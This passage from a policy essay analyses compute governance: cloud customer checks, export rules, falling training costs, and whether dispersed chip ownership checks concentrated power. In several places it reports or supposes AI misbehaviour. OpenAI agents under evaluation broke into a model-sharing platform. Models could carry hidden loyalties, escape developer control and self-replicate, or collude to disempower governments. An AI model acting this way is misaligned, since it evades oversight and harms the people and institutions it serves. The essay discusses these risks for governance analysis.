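Any register also depends on recognising the same customer each time. When Egan and Heim wrote their paper, American companies were about to start telling FinCEN who owned them, which would have made it harder to hide behind shell companies. FinCEN has since exempted American companies, and PYMNTS's *FinCEN Killed the Beneficial Ownership Database but Banks Still Need the Data* (2026) describes the resulting gap in banks' information. Compute providers would have the same gap, and small ones would find it hardest to fill. The 25% rule is also weak when a customer has many owners.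 If five people own equal shares, none reaches 25%, and the provider has to work out who has substantial control.

Exempting small providers would avoid the problem of fixed costs but leave part of the market unchecked. If the exemption covered firms with up to 1,000 chips, 300 such firms could together have 300,000 chips, nearly 50 times what a run at the GPT-4 level needs over 90 days. A minimum size for the customer's order makes more sense than one for the provider. Egan and Heim propose something similar, with a light identity check for cloud customers in general and a full investigation only near the threshold. A small firm could then send the customer's name and monthly total to the register and leave any investigation to the regulator. This would move much of the cost from the firm to the government, and it seems the most promising arrangement for a market with many providers.

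### The state of the law

The Commerce Department has not put its January 2024 proposal into effect. According to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, the proposal had three main parts. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify their foreign customers. They would also have had to report any training runs they knew those customers were doing, as President Biden's order called for. Finally, the department could have restricted access for certain people or countries. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that a run was taking place, so a company couldn't have avoided the duty to report by refusing to look.

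AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed rather than final. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* describes the two presidential orders on which the rule rested. President Trump's January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity covers identity checks. President Biden's AI order, since revoked, was the main basis for reports on large training runs.

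Congress has worked on a related problem. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but the Commerce Department had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require licences for remote access and punish violations. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it in late July as still moving through Congress. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A narrow definition would matter more in a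 market with many unusual rental arrangements.

A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Careful providers might report misuse, but the bill would do little about careless ones.

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has used its existing powers to require exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule targets data centres in third countries and narrows the department's old position without fully reversing it. Data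 centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. In 90 days, that many chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the European threshold.

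To comply, a data centre has to know who its large customers are and who owns them, so the rule amounts to a customer check for one group of foreign companies. It also partly addresses split use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a single whole. That should cover one operator with many sites, but it is less clear whether it covers one customer of several unconnected firms. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names how sites are added up as a key issue to raise.

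None of these American measures would require a cloud company to identify an American customer. The EU AI Act places its compute-based duties on model providers rather than companies that rent out chips, and Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all three governments relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

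Banking has an international system to stop customers from moving to a laxer country. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and lists countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national agencies share intelligence through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim wanted a similar body for compute, because strict American checks might drive customers who value privacy to providers abroad. They suggested that the United States could, if necessary, withhold chips from countries that refused to take part. That threat would have less effect on a country that could buy chips from Huawei.

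## How much safety dispersal costs once training gets cheaper

Dispersed ownership makes customer checks and some reporting duties harder to enforce, but that costs safety only if enforcing them would have prevented harm. The safety cost of dispersal is the harm that oversight would have prevented under concentrated ownership and would not prevent under dispersed ownership. Let H be the expected harm from dangerous training runs if nobody oversaw them, c the share of it that oversight prevents when ownership is concentrated, and d the share it prevents when ownership is dispersed. Then

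cost = H × (c − d).

Suppose H is 100 in some unit of harm. If an overseer would prevent 60 under concentrated ownership and 40 under dispersed ownership, dispersal adds 20 units of harm. If the overseer would prevent only 10 under concentrated ownership, dispersal can't add more than 10, even if it leaves the overseer unable to see any training. Dispersal can therefore add more harm where oversight is effective than where it is weak. By this measure, it would add less under the American state laws than under the European one, because only the European law requires a run to be announced in advance.

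An overseer can fail to detect a dangerous training run before the harm occurs, learn of it too late to prepare, or know about the run or the finished model but be unable to stop it. Late warning is easy to overlook because the overseer does eventually find out. If a developer trains a model for 90 days and tests it for another 90, advance notice gives the European Commission about six months to act, all of which it loses if it first hears of the model on the day of its release.

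A training run that needs 32,000 chips is hard to miss, and fairly easy to stop if it takes place in a single data centre. How long this helps with oversight depends on how quickly dangerous models become cheaper to train.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish also considered the 10^26 threshold inadequate on its own because it can miss capable models. He gave the example of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke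 into a platform for sharing AI models. The rules did not cover that incident because they relied on the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) the same day. The article is mainly about whether laboratories could use pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions before reinforcement learning, to decide when to slow down. It also explains the low compute figures, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both statements. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement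 learning. If an efficient training method leaks, others may therefore be able to use it with far less compute than it took to find.

There was an earlier hint in March 2025, when the software developer Willison (2025) quoted a note that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had added to an article on new models. Anthropic had contacted Mollick to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger, but in December 2026 a surprising number of them were still below the threshold.

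McCandlish did not name the models above 10^26 FLOP or give a figure for any single model. The total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to a LessWrong user's post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). It is unclear whether it also includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the EU AI Act counts. Some Claude models probably fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, since McCandlish expects Anthropic's proposed lower threshold to bring more of them under regulation. McCandlish also expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. An efficient developer can stay below a compute threshold that a less efficient one would exceed in training an equally capable model.

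The figures also weaken an argument that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had made a few days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden small developers and was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Most of this year's Claude models took less than a tenth of that 10^27 FLOP. Small developers might still find the duties expensive, however much computing power the leading companies use.

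On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than the plan allows for, smaller clusters could exploit those advances too. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

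Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the hardware behind large models, was less alarmed. Nesov argued that "most" models could easily exclude the largest ones, such as Anthropic's Fable series, and that the important figure is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods need about a third as much compute. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take 10^26 FLOP, or 32,000 chips for 90 days, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov is right that the typical model matters less than the most dangerous one, and if these guesses are about right, a small owner can't yet train such a model from scratch.

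### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms and data are lowering the compute requirement, a trend that Epoch AI calls software progress. To measure it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

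where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

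This figure is very uncertain. The three families gave quite different values of k, and the plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. Older estimates are lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, at which a run needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

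The table applies these rates to a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train. It shows how many chips a developer would need to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

| Yearly gain | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 32,000 | 19,000 | 11,300 | 6,700 | 6 years 8 months |
| 3-fold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 3 years 2 months |
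| 6-fold | 32,000 | 5,300 | 890 | 150 | 1 year 11 months |

At the sixfold rate, an owner of 1,000 chips, working alone, could match today's 10^26 FLOP model before the end of 2028. Training for longer would hardly bring that forward. A year-long run on the same chips could start after about 14 months, but it would finish at nearly the same time as a 90-day run that started nine months later with better methods. Newer chips would help a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. An owner who could replace the 1,000 chips with newer ones at the original cost could start the 90-day run after about 20 months instead of 23.

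Small owners may not get the full sixfold gain, partly because laboratories keep their best methods secret. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". An outsider has to rediscover such methods, wait for someone to publish them, or steal them.

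Some methods also save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that replaced an older network design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The switch was worth a sixfold increase in compute at about 10^15 FLOP and a 28-fold increase at about 10^17. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they had too little data to test that assumption. If many methods behave like the Transformer, an owner of 1,000 chips will be able to do less than progress at the largest laboratories suggests.

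Lack of skill is another obstacle. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that large-scale training is difficult engineering, so having the chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. But AI systems already do part of this work, and McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as they take over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. If so, the sixfold rate could be too low for the next few years, even though it is too high for small owners today.

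### More owners who can act alone

As the requirement falls, more owners can train a dangerous model without a partner. Suppose each capable owner has a 1% chance, over some period, of starting a reckless run, meaning one that a careful overseer would have stopped. With n independent owners, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^n.

The risk of at least one reckless run is 18% with 20 owners and more than 99.99% with 1,000. To keep it at 18% with 1,000 owners, each owner's chance of a reckless run would have to fall about 50-fold, to 0.02%.

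These extra runs are a separate loss from the weakening of oversight. They raise H, the harm that would occur if nobody intervened, to some higher figure H′. The total increase in harm is then

H × (c − d) + (H′ − H) × (1 − d).

In the earlier example, dispersal cut the share of harm prevented from 60% to 40%, which increased the remaining harm by 20. If dispersal also raised H from 100 to 150, the extra runs would add another 50 × 0.6 = 30, for a total increase of 50. A higher H would therefore increase harm even if the overseer saw as much as before, unless it stopped every dangerous run.

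A harmful training run can go ahead even if every owner means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a group whose members all want to do good and can each take some step alone. Each member estimates whether the step would be beneficial, and some estimates are too high. Because one person is enough, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic member. Suppose a harmful training run has a true value of −2.3, each owner's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and an owner goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. A single owner would go ahead about 1% of the time, but among 1,000 owners at least one almost certainly would.

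Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should hold back and give weight to what the group as a whole would decide. Owners could do this by sharing their safety tests and discussing risky projects before starting them, but that wouldn't restrain an owner who ignored the others.

The calculation assumes that owners decide independently, which is unlikely because they read the same research and may share insurers, lawyers and regulators. Suppose that nobody takes risks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a race for profit or military advantage gives every owner a 10% chance of a reckless run. The average is still 1% per owner per year. The chance of at least one such run in any year is about 9% with 20 owners and 10% with 1,000, so adding owners barely raises the risk. Real owners would probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Many would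 also use their chips for other work, such as analyzing medical images or forecasting the weather, and would never consider training a frontier model.

Owners who need partners are a much smaller risk, but this protection can disappear quickly. If 1,000 owners each have 1,000 chips, 33 of them must currently work together to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The next table shows the chance that enough owners would be willing, again assuming a 1% chance for each owner, independent decisions and a sixfold yearly gain. It ignores the losses from pooling.

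| | Owners needed | Chance that enough are willing |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 33 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| After 1 year | 6 | 93% |
| After 2 years | 1 | More than 99.99% |

The middle figure is too high as a real-world estimate, because the six willing owners would also have to find one another and agree on terms, and somebody they approached might alert the authorities. Still, needing several partners gives little protection once the number needed is smaller than the number of willing owners, which averages ten in this example.

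The worst way to distribute a fixed stock of chips is therefore among many owners who are each just large enough to act alone. A million chips divided equally in this way would have 31 owners today. At the sixfold rate, they would have about 190 after one year, 1,100 after two and 6,700 after three.

A distribution that is safe when it is designed can therefore become the worst possible one even if no chips change owners. The 1,000 owners with 1,000 chips each would reach that point in about two years. Households with one chip each would reach it in almost six years, though the rate may not be reliable when extrapolated that far.

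### Stopping a run or a finished model

Cheaper training also leaves less time to intervene. A run that takes 90 days on 32,000 chips today would take 15 days after one year of sixfold progress and two and a half days after two, if the owner kept using all the chips. An overseer that needs a month to investigate would then be too late to stop the run. The problem also exists when ownership is concentrated, but an overseer can at least agree on inspections with a few known owners before any run begins.

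How easily an overseer can stop a run depends more on whether owners pool their machines than on how widely ownership is dispersed. If one owner trains a model on 890 chips at a single site, an authority that finds the site can order the owner to switch them off. Pooled runs are harder to stop because they are designed to continue when machines drop out. Pluralis-8B kept training although machines left 607 times, and the software handles a machine withdrawn under a court order the same way as a broken one. An authority would have to reach the coordinator, if there is one, or most of the participants at once. Kryś and colleagues report that people who work on decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution yet.

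Cheaper training could make this problem less common, since an owner who can train a model alone has little reason to join a pool. The overseer's difficulty would then be finding the right owner among thousands.

A finished model is much harder to withdraw, because anyone who has the file containing its weights can copy it. However, Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities less widely than one might think, because running it on a large scale takes specialised chips, usually in big clusters that few people can afford. An authority can still intervene where models are run on that scale.

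How much this helps depends on the danger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold one copy. That might be enough for someone who wants help with a biological weapon, and no authority could count on finding 13 chips. An AI system that tried to run millions of copies of itself would need large clusters, and their owners could refuse to host it. Dispersed ownership weakens this defence, because thousands of owners would have to refuse instead of a handful. Developers are also working on ways to run models over peer-to-peer networks, which would weaken it further.

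### Whether thresholds would leak anyway

One could conclude that dispersal adds little to the danger, because compute thresholds will stop working whoever owns the chips. The rental market supports this view. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 32,000 chips for 90 days costs about $138 million. If training costs fall sixfold each year, an equally capable model would cost about $3.8 million after two years and $650,000 after three, when it would need only about 150 chips. Thousands of organisations could pay that, and they could rent the chips from Amazon or Google. An order for 150 chips wouldn't stand out among the cloud companies' ordinary business, so concentrated ownership would hardly help an overseer notice it.

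Developers can also avoid most of the training by starting from published weights or by distillation, which trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the final training run doesn't reflect all the compute behind such a model. Their sixfold rate therefore omits one of the main ways small developers catch up. Kryś and colleagues treat decentralised training as one driver of the spread of capabilities, alongside distillation, better algorithms and better hardware. If companies stopped publishing weights, decentralised training would become more important, because groups without a large cluster would lose their easiest starting point.

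The opposite conclusion is that cheaper training makes small unseen holdings more dangerous. The roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that inspectors might miss under *AI 2040: Plan A* are enough for nine runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. After two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, the same chips could train more than 330 equally capable models in that time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes a similar point about limits on AI research in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), warning that developers could get round almost any such limit by doing "prohibited things with compute that isn't effectively monitored". If dispersal increases the share of chips that nobody monitors, that increase becomes more dangerous as training gets cheaper.

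Both conclusions are partly right, because they apply to different kinds of oversight. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP already misses most of this year's Claude models, so it provides little protection for dispersal to weaken. A system that tracked nearly every advanced chip would prevent much more harm, but it could lose much of that ability if chips were widely scattered.

How much dispersal reduces safety also depends on the age of a capability. Once anyone can download a model that has it, monitoring training runs can't keep it from spreading, so who owns the chips hardly matters. Dispersal reduces safety most in the period after a leading laboratory develops a dangerous capability, while others still need a lot of compute to reproduce it. If the leader used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an owner of 1,000 chips would need about two and a half years to catch up, with training efficiency improving sixfold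 each year. Owners who pooled their chips could do it sooner, and an overseer that had lost track of them would have no warning.

### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that if a dangerous capability will eventually spread, society should use the time before it does to prepare. This period, which she calls an adaptation buffer, begins when a leading developer shows that a capability is possible and ends when almost anyone can afford it. Toner prefers this approach to trying to stop the spread permanently, which would require ever more intrusive control as the necessary compute fell. Governments could, for example, prepare for biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving the detection of outbreaks. Software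 companies could prepare for cyberattacks by using the new models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had equally good ones.

Kryś and colleagues endorse Toner's call for research on society's resilience. They think governments may not need to intervene in decentralised AI if it stays well behind the frontier and defences are good enough, especially since decentralised AI also has benefits. This position is attractive to supporters of dispersed ownership because a vaccine or a software patch works just as well when nobody knows who owns the chips.

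But the buffer is useful only if defenders know that it has begun. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that the developers with the most compute will usually discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread, so it is especially important that they share what they find. That requires oversight of a few large developers, and dispersing compute among smaller owners needn't interfere with it. At present, part of the buffer passes before the public hears anything. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies and test such models, which could give defenders an earlier start.

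Defences are a better substitute for visibility against misuse by people, where the likely targets and methods are partly known, than against an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Nobody knows in advance what such a system would attack, and it might be better at finding weaknesses than the defenders' own tools. Being able to detect and stop the training run is therefore worth more against that danger.

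The length of the buffer is also uncertain. An owner with 1,000 chips could do training that takes 32,000 today after 38 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after 23 months if it improves sixfold. An electricity company that needed three years to replace vulnerable control software would finish two months before the buffer ended at the slower rate, but 13 months after it ended at the faster one. The buffer would end immediately if the model's weights were published or stolen.

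## The case for dispersed compute as a check on power

Reckless training runs are only half of the comparison. People who want compute spread widely believe that concentrated compute could itself lead to catastrophe, because its owner might no longer need anyone else's consent. Their argument goes like this:

1. Rulers and companies depend on workers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI may end that dependence.
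2. Whoever controls the compute will then control the substitute for those people.
3. If many independent parties own the compute, they can withhold it from someone who tries to seize power, compete with that person or defend themselves.
4. People can bargain for a share of the compute only while others still need their work.

The conclusion is that compute should be widely owned before the dependence on people ends.

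### Power without cooperation

A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to carry out the order, police to clear the streets and soldiers who will stay loyal. Any of them can refuse, and some attempts to seize power have failed because enough of them refused. This dependence on other people also has slower effects in ordinary times. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and a company that is short of engineers has to pay them well.

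Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour. People also influence them directly by voting and buying. As AI replaces human work and judgement, both kinds of influence could shrink gradually, without anyone planning to take power.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson and co-authors describe three ways AI could help people seize power suddenly. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only one person. A developer could secretly train its models to serve the developer's own ends, and the government might then adopt them. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

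Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company could get that far ahead. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI speeds up AI research enormously, the same few months will cover a much larger difference in ability. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a company six months behind needs about 6^0.5 ≈ 2.4 times as much compute to match the leader. If research went ten times faster, six months would contain five years of progress at the old rate, and the company would need about 6^5 ≈ 7,800 times as much. Nobody knows whether research will accelerate that much.

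In that situation, Cotra writes, the police and the army might have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

The claim that controlling compute would be enough to replace people's cooperation is weaker than the claim that AI could replace it. Replacing soldiers also takes drones or robots, and the factories to build them. Replacing officials takes a capable model as well as chips, and the model's developer may have decided whose instructions it follows. Control of compute is necessary for this kind of power, but it may not be enough.

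### Which proposals involve hardware

Most of these writers don't ask for dispersed ownership of chips. Kulveit and colleagues want better measures of how much influence people still have, limits on AI's influence, and stronger democratic institutions. Davidson and co-authors want developers to give several parties access to powerful models and to let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties.

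Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside party would verify that they do both. Keeping several companies at the same level would be another way to prevent dominance, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam goes further towards dispersal. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up in the United States hearing family stories about it. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he calls concentration of power "the greatest risk" and argues for giving many people access to many different models. He argues that competition between several companies with closed models would already be much better than one dominant laboratory, and that models anyone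 can download would help further. His proposals mainly concern models and access to them.

People who argue for spreading hardware don't trust central providers to keep access to AI open. Kryś and colleagues cite Laine and Drago for the view that preventing disempowerment requires AI capabilities to be widely spread, and that people cannot rely on centralised providers to spread them. Some supporters of this approach hope that home computers will eventually be able to run strong models. Kryś and colleagues consider cheap, collectively owned models a possible solution, but take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall.

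People who distrust cloud providers have a good reason to want their own chips as well as access to a provider's. A cloud company can cut off its customers, and one helping someone seize power would probably ignore a law requiring it to keep selling. Someone with a downloaded model and enough chips to run it could continue without the provider.

Running a trillion-parameter model takes about 13 H100s, far fewer than the 32,000 needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. An owner whose chip count falls between these figures can run a strong model but can't train one from scratch. An owner of 1,000 chips, for example, could run 76 copies of the model.

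This range is the most attractive for anyone who wants both political balance and safety. It may not last, because at the sixfold rate an owner of 1,000 chips could also train such a model within about two years. It also would not prevent owners from modifying the models they downloaded.

### Whether scattered chips add up

Owners who only want to run models for their own defence don't have to pool their machines. Owners who want to compete with the leading laboratories do. At the end of 2025, everyone outside the five largest owners had about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Google's 5 million. Suppose that a quarter of this joined one training run, and that the machines worked at 63% of the speed of a single cluster, as in the Pluralis-8B run. The result would be

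5.9 million × 0.25 × 0.63 ≈ 0.93 million,

less than a fifth of what Google has, even with other large companies' chips included.

Better methods of decentralised training won't necessarily close this gap. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any such method quickly if it improves on what they use. They also note that very fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which most people can't afford as a result. Decentralised projects may have an advantage in data, because people and companies hold far more private information, such as recordings and data from cars, than is publicly available. Owners might let a shared model learn from this data if it never left their machines.

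*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and political power, contrasts this with the history of the computer. Mainframes in the 1960s were large and expensive, and smaller machines later spread computing to many more people. AI is instead concentrating in ever larger data centres, because more compute, data and electricity make models more capable. A given ability still becomes cheaper over time, so small owners will have something like last year's AI. That could be enough to defend an ordinary business against ordinary criminals, but it would be of little use against a company whose lead had grown as Cotra fears.

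Owners can stop a would-be ruler by withholding chips only if the ruler needs those chips. Suppose, for illustration, that one H100-equivalent could replace one official. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, with little more than 2% of the world's compute, could then replace 1.1 million officials, and it would make no difference if every other owner refused to help. Refusal therefore protects people only if every holding is small, however many owners there are.

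Owners also need to organise in order to refuse, since each can earn money by renting out chips while the others hold back. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that coordinates local actors, sets boundaries and steps in when things go wrong. An association of compute owners could provide such a framework. But if the association could direct its members' chips, whoever captured it would have the concentrated power it was meant to prevent.

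Owners of computing power may be less independent than they look if they all run the same few models. A hidden loyalty in one of those models would then affect a thousand owners at once. A similar problem could arise by accident, because developers train their systems in broadly similar ways. Cotra warns that the AI systems of two rival armies might both have goals that nobody intended, and might cooperate to disempower both governments even if those goals differed. Having many models from different developers would reduce this danger more than having many chip owners.

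### Owners who sell or obey

People who receive a valuable asset often sell it. In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many soon sold theirs for cash. Households that owned compute would face the same temptation. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, a chip earns about $17,500 a year, so a household would forgo that much by refusing to rent its chip to a customer it distrusted.

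A law could forbid people to sell their chips, much as it forbids them to sell their votes. But a ban on sales wouldn't be enough, because a long lease transfers nearly the same control. If the law also banned renting, most of the chips would sit idle much of the time, making this safeguard against concentrated power very expensive for the country.

Owners are also vulnerable to force. Legal title protects them well against a company, which cannot take the chips without going to court, but much less against a government that ignores the courts. If a thousand owners keep their machines in the same data centre, soldiers can seize all the machines at once. One reader of Cotra's essay, Linch, considers partial or full nationalisation of the AI companies more likely than a company overpowering the state. That danger makes it more important to keep the machines in several countries, under governments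 that don't obey one another.

People might lose influence over what they own even if nobody interferes with their ownership. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital may not preserve people's power. An owner who leaves every decision to an AI manager, and can no longer follow its reasoning, has an income but little control. In that case, dispersed ownership could spread the profits widely while a few AI systems still made the decisions.

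The point about timing is stronger. People have more to bargain with while others need their work, and the rapid growth of compute gives them an opportunity to gain a share of it. If the world's stock grows from 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of this year to 125 million a year later, 75 million will be new. A rule that reserved half of all new chips for small owners would give them 30% of the total in one year without confiscating any existing chips. The same growth makes dispersal hard to maintain. If small owners had half of today's stock and bought nothing for a year, their share would fall to 20%.

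### When attackers have the same tools

Supporters of wide access expect defenders to benefit most from it. Naam argues that people need powerful AI to secure their own websites, and wants developers to use one another's models to check their own. Cotra accepts part of this reasoning, because developers already need AI to repair software flaws as fast as AI discovers them. Wide access might also help against an AI system that escaped its developer's control, because the system would face many capable rivals instead of an unprepared world. This would work only if the rivals were nearly as capable as the escaped system and did not side with it.

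Software is relatively easy to defend because a company can repair a flaw once and send the correction to every customer. In a passage quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that the attacker has an advantage in biology. A disease spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require someone to organise large numbers of people quickly. Owning chips does not help a household make vaccines, so dispersed compute could help an attacker without giving the victims an equivalent defence.

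*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, describes how open systems could go wrong. In "Decentralised mayhem", a company publishes a capable agent with safeguards against misuse, and a research collective removes the safeguards within months. Hackers use the altered versions to attack small companies and town governments. The victims have to buy protection from companies with closed models, and governments ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As a result, customers become more dependent on the large companies that openness was initially a counterweight to.

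The scenario concerns models with published weights, so it could happen even if five companies owned every data centre. It is also a story written to test policies, and CFG gives it no probability. In another CFG scenario, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. CFG concludes that models with published weights help to prevent concentrated power but need strong defences against misuse.

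### Concentration as a catastrophe in its own right

Many supporters of dispersal think a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe of the same order as a dangerous AI system. They therefore see political balance as part of safety, not as a separate benefit to weigh against it, like lower prices or faster innovation. If they are right, the choice between dispersed and concentrated compute involves weighing one safety risk against another.

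In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam attributes some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century to the concentration of power in one person, government or group. AI could also remove several of the ways dictatorships have ended. AI soldiers wouldn't change sides unless somebody had trained them to, and AI surveillance could find a conspiracy before it had more than a few members. If one government dominated the world, no foreign country would be left to help its opponents or show its citizens another way to live.

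Some people who study uncontrolled AI also see it as a political danger. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for immediate action to protect democracy and human rights.

There are also good reasons to weigh the two dangers differently. Concentrated ownership could lead to a seizure of power, whereas a reckless training run is itself the dangerous act. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and none has overthrown a government. Countries have other protections against a dominant company, including competition law, taxation and public ownership. Most people would also survive a dictatorship, so their descendants might eventually recover from it, which would be impossible after extinction.

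Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want AI in few hands, because more than a century of experience supports the fear of tyranny, while the fear of runaway AI is based on hypotheticals. This comparison is too favourable to dispersal. History shows what tyrants do, but no ruler has yet been able to manage without people, and the case for dispersed compute is urgent only if one could. Both dangers therefore depend on untested forecasts about AI. A reader of Naam's essay also objects that variety isn't always good, giving the example of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

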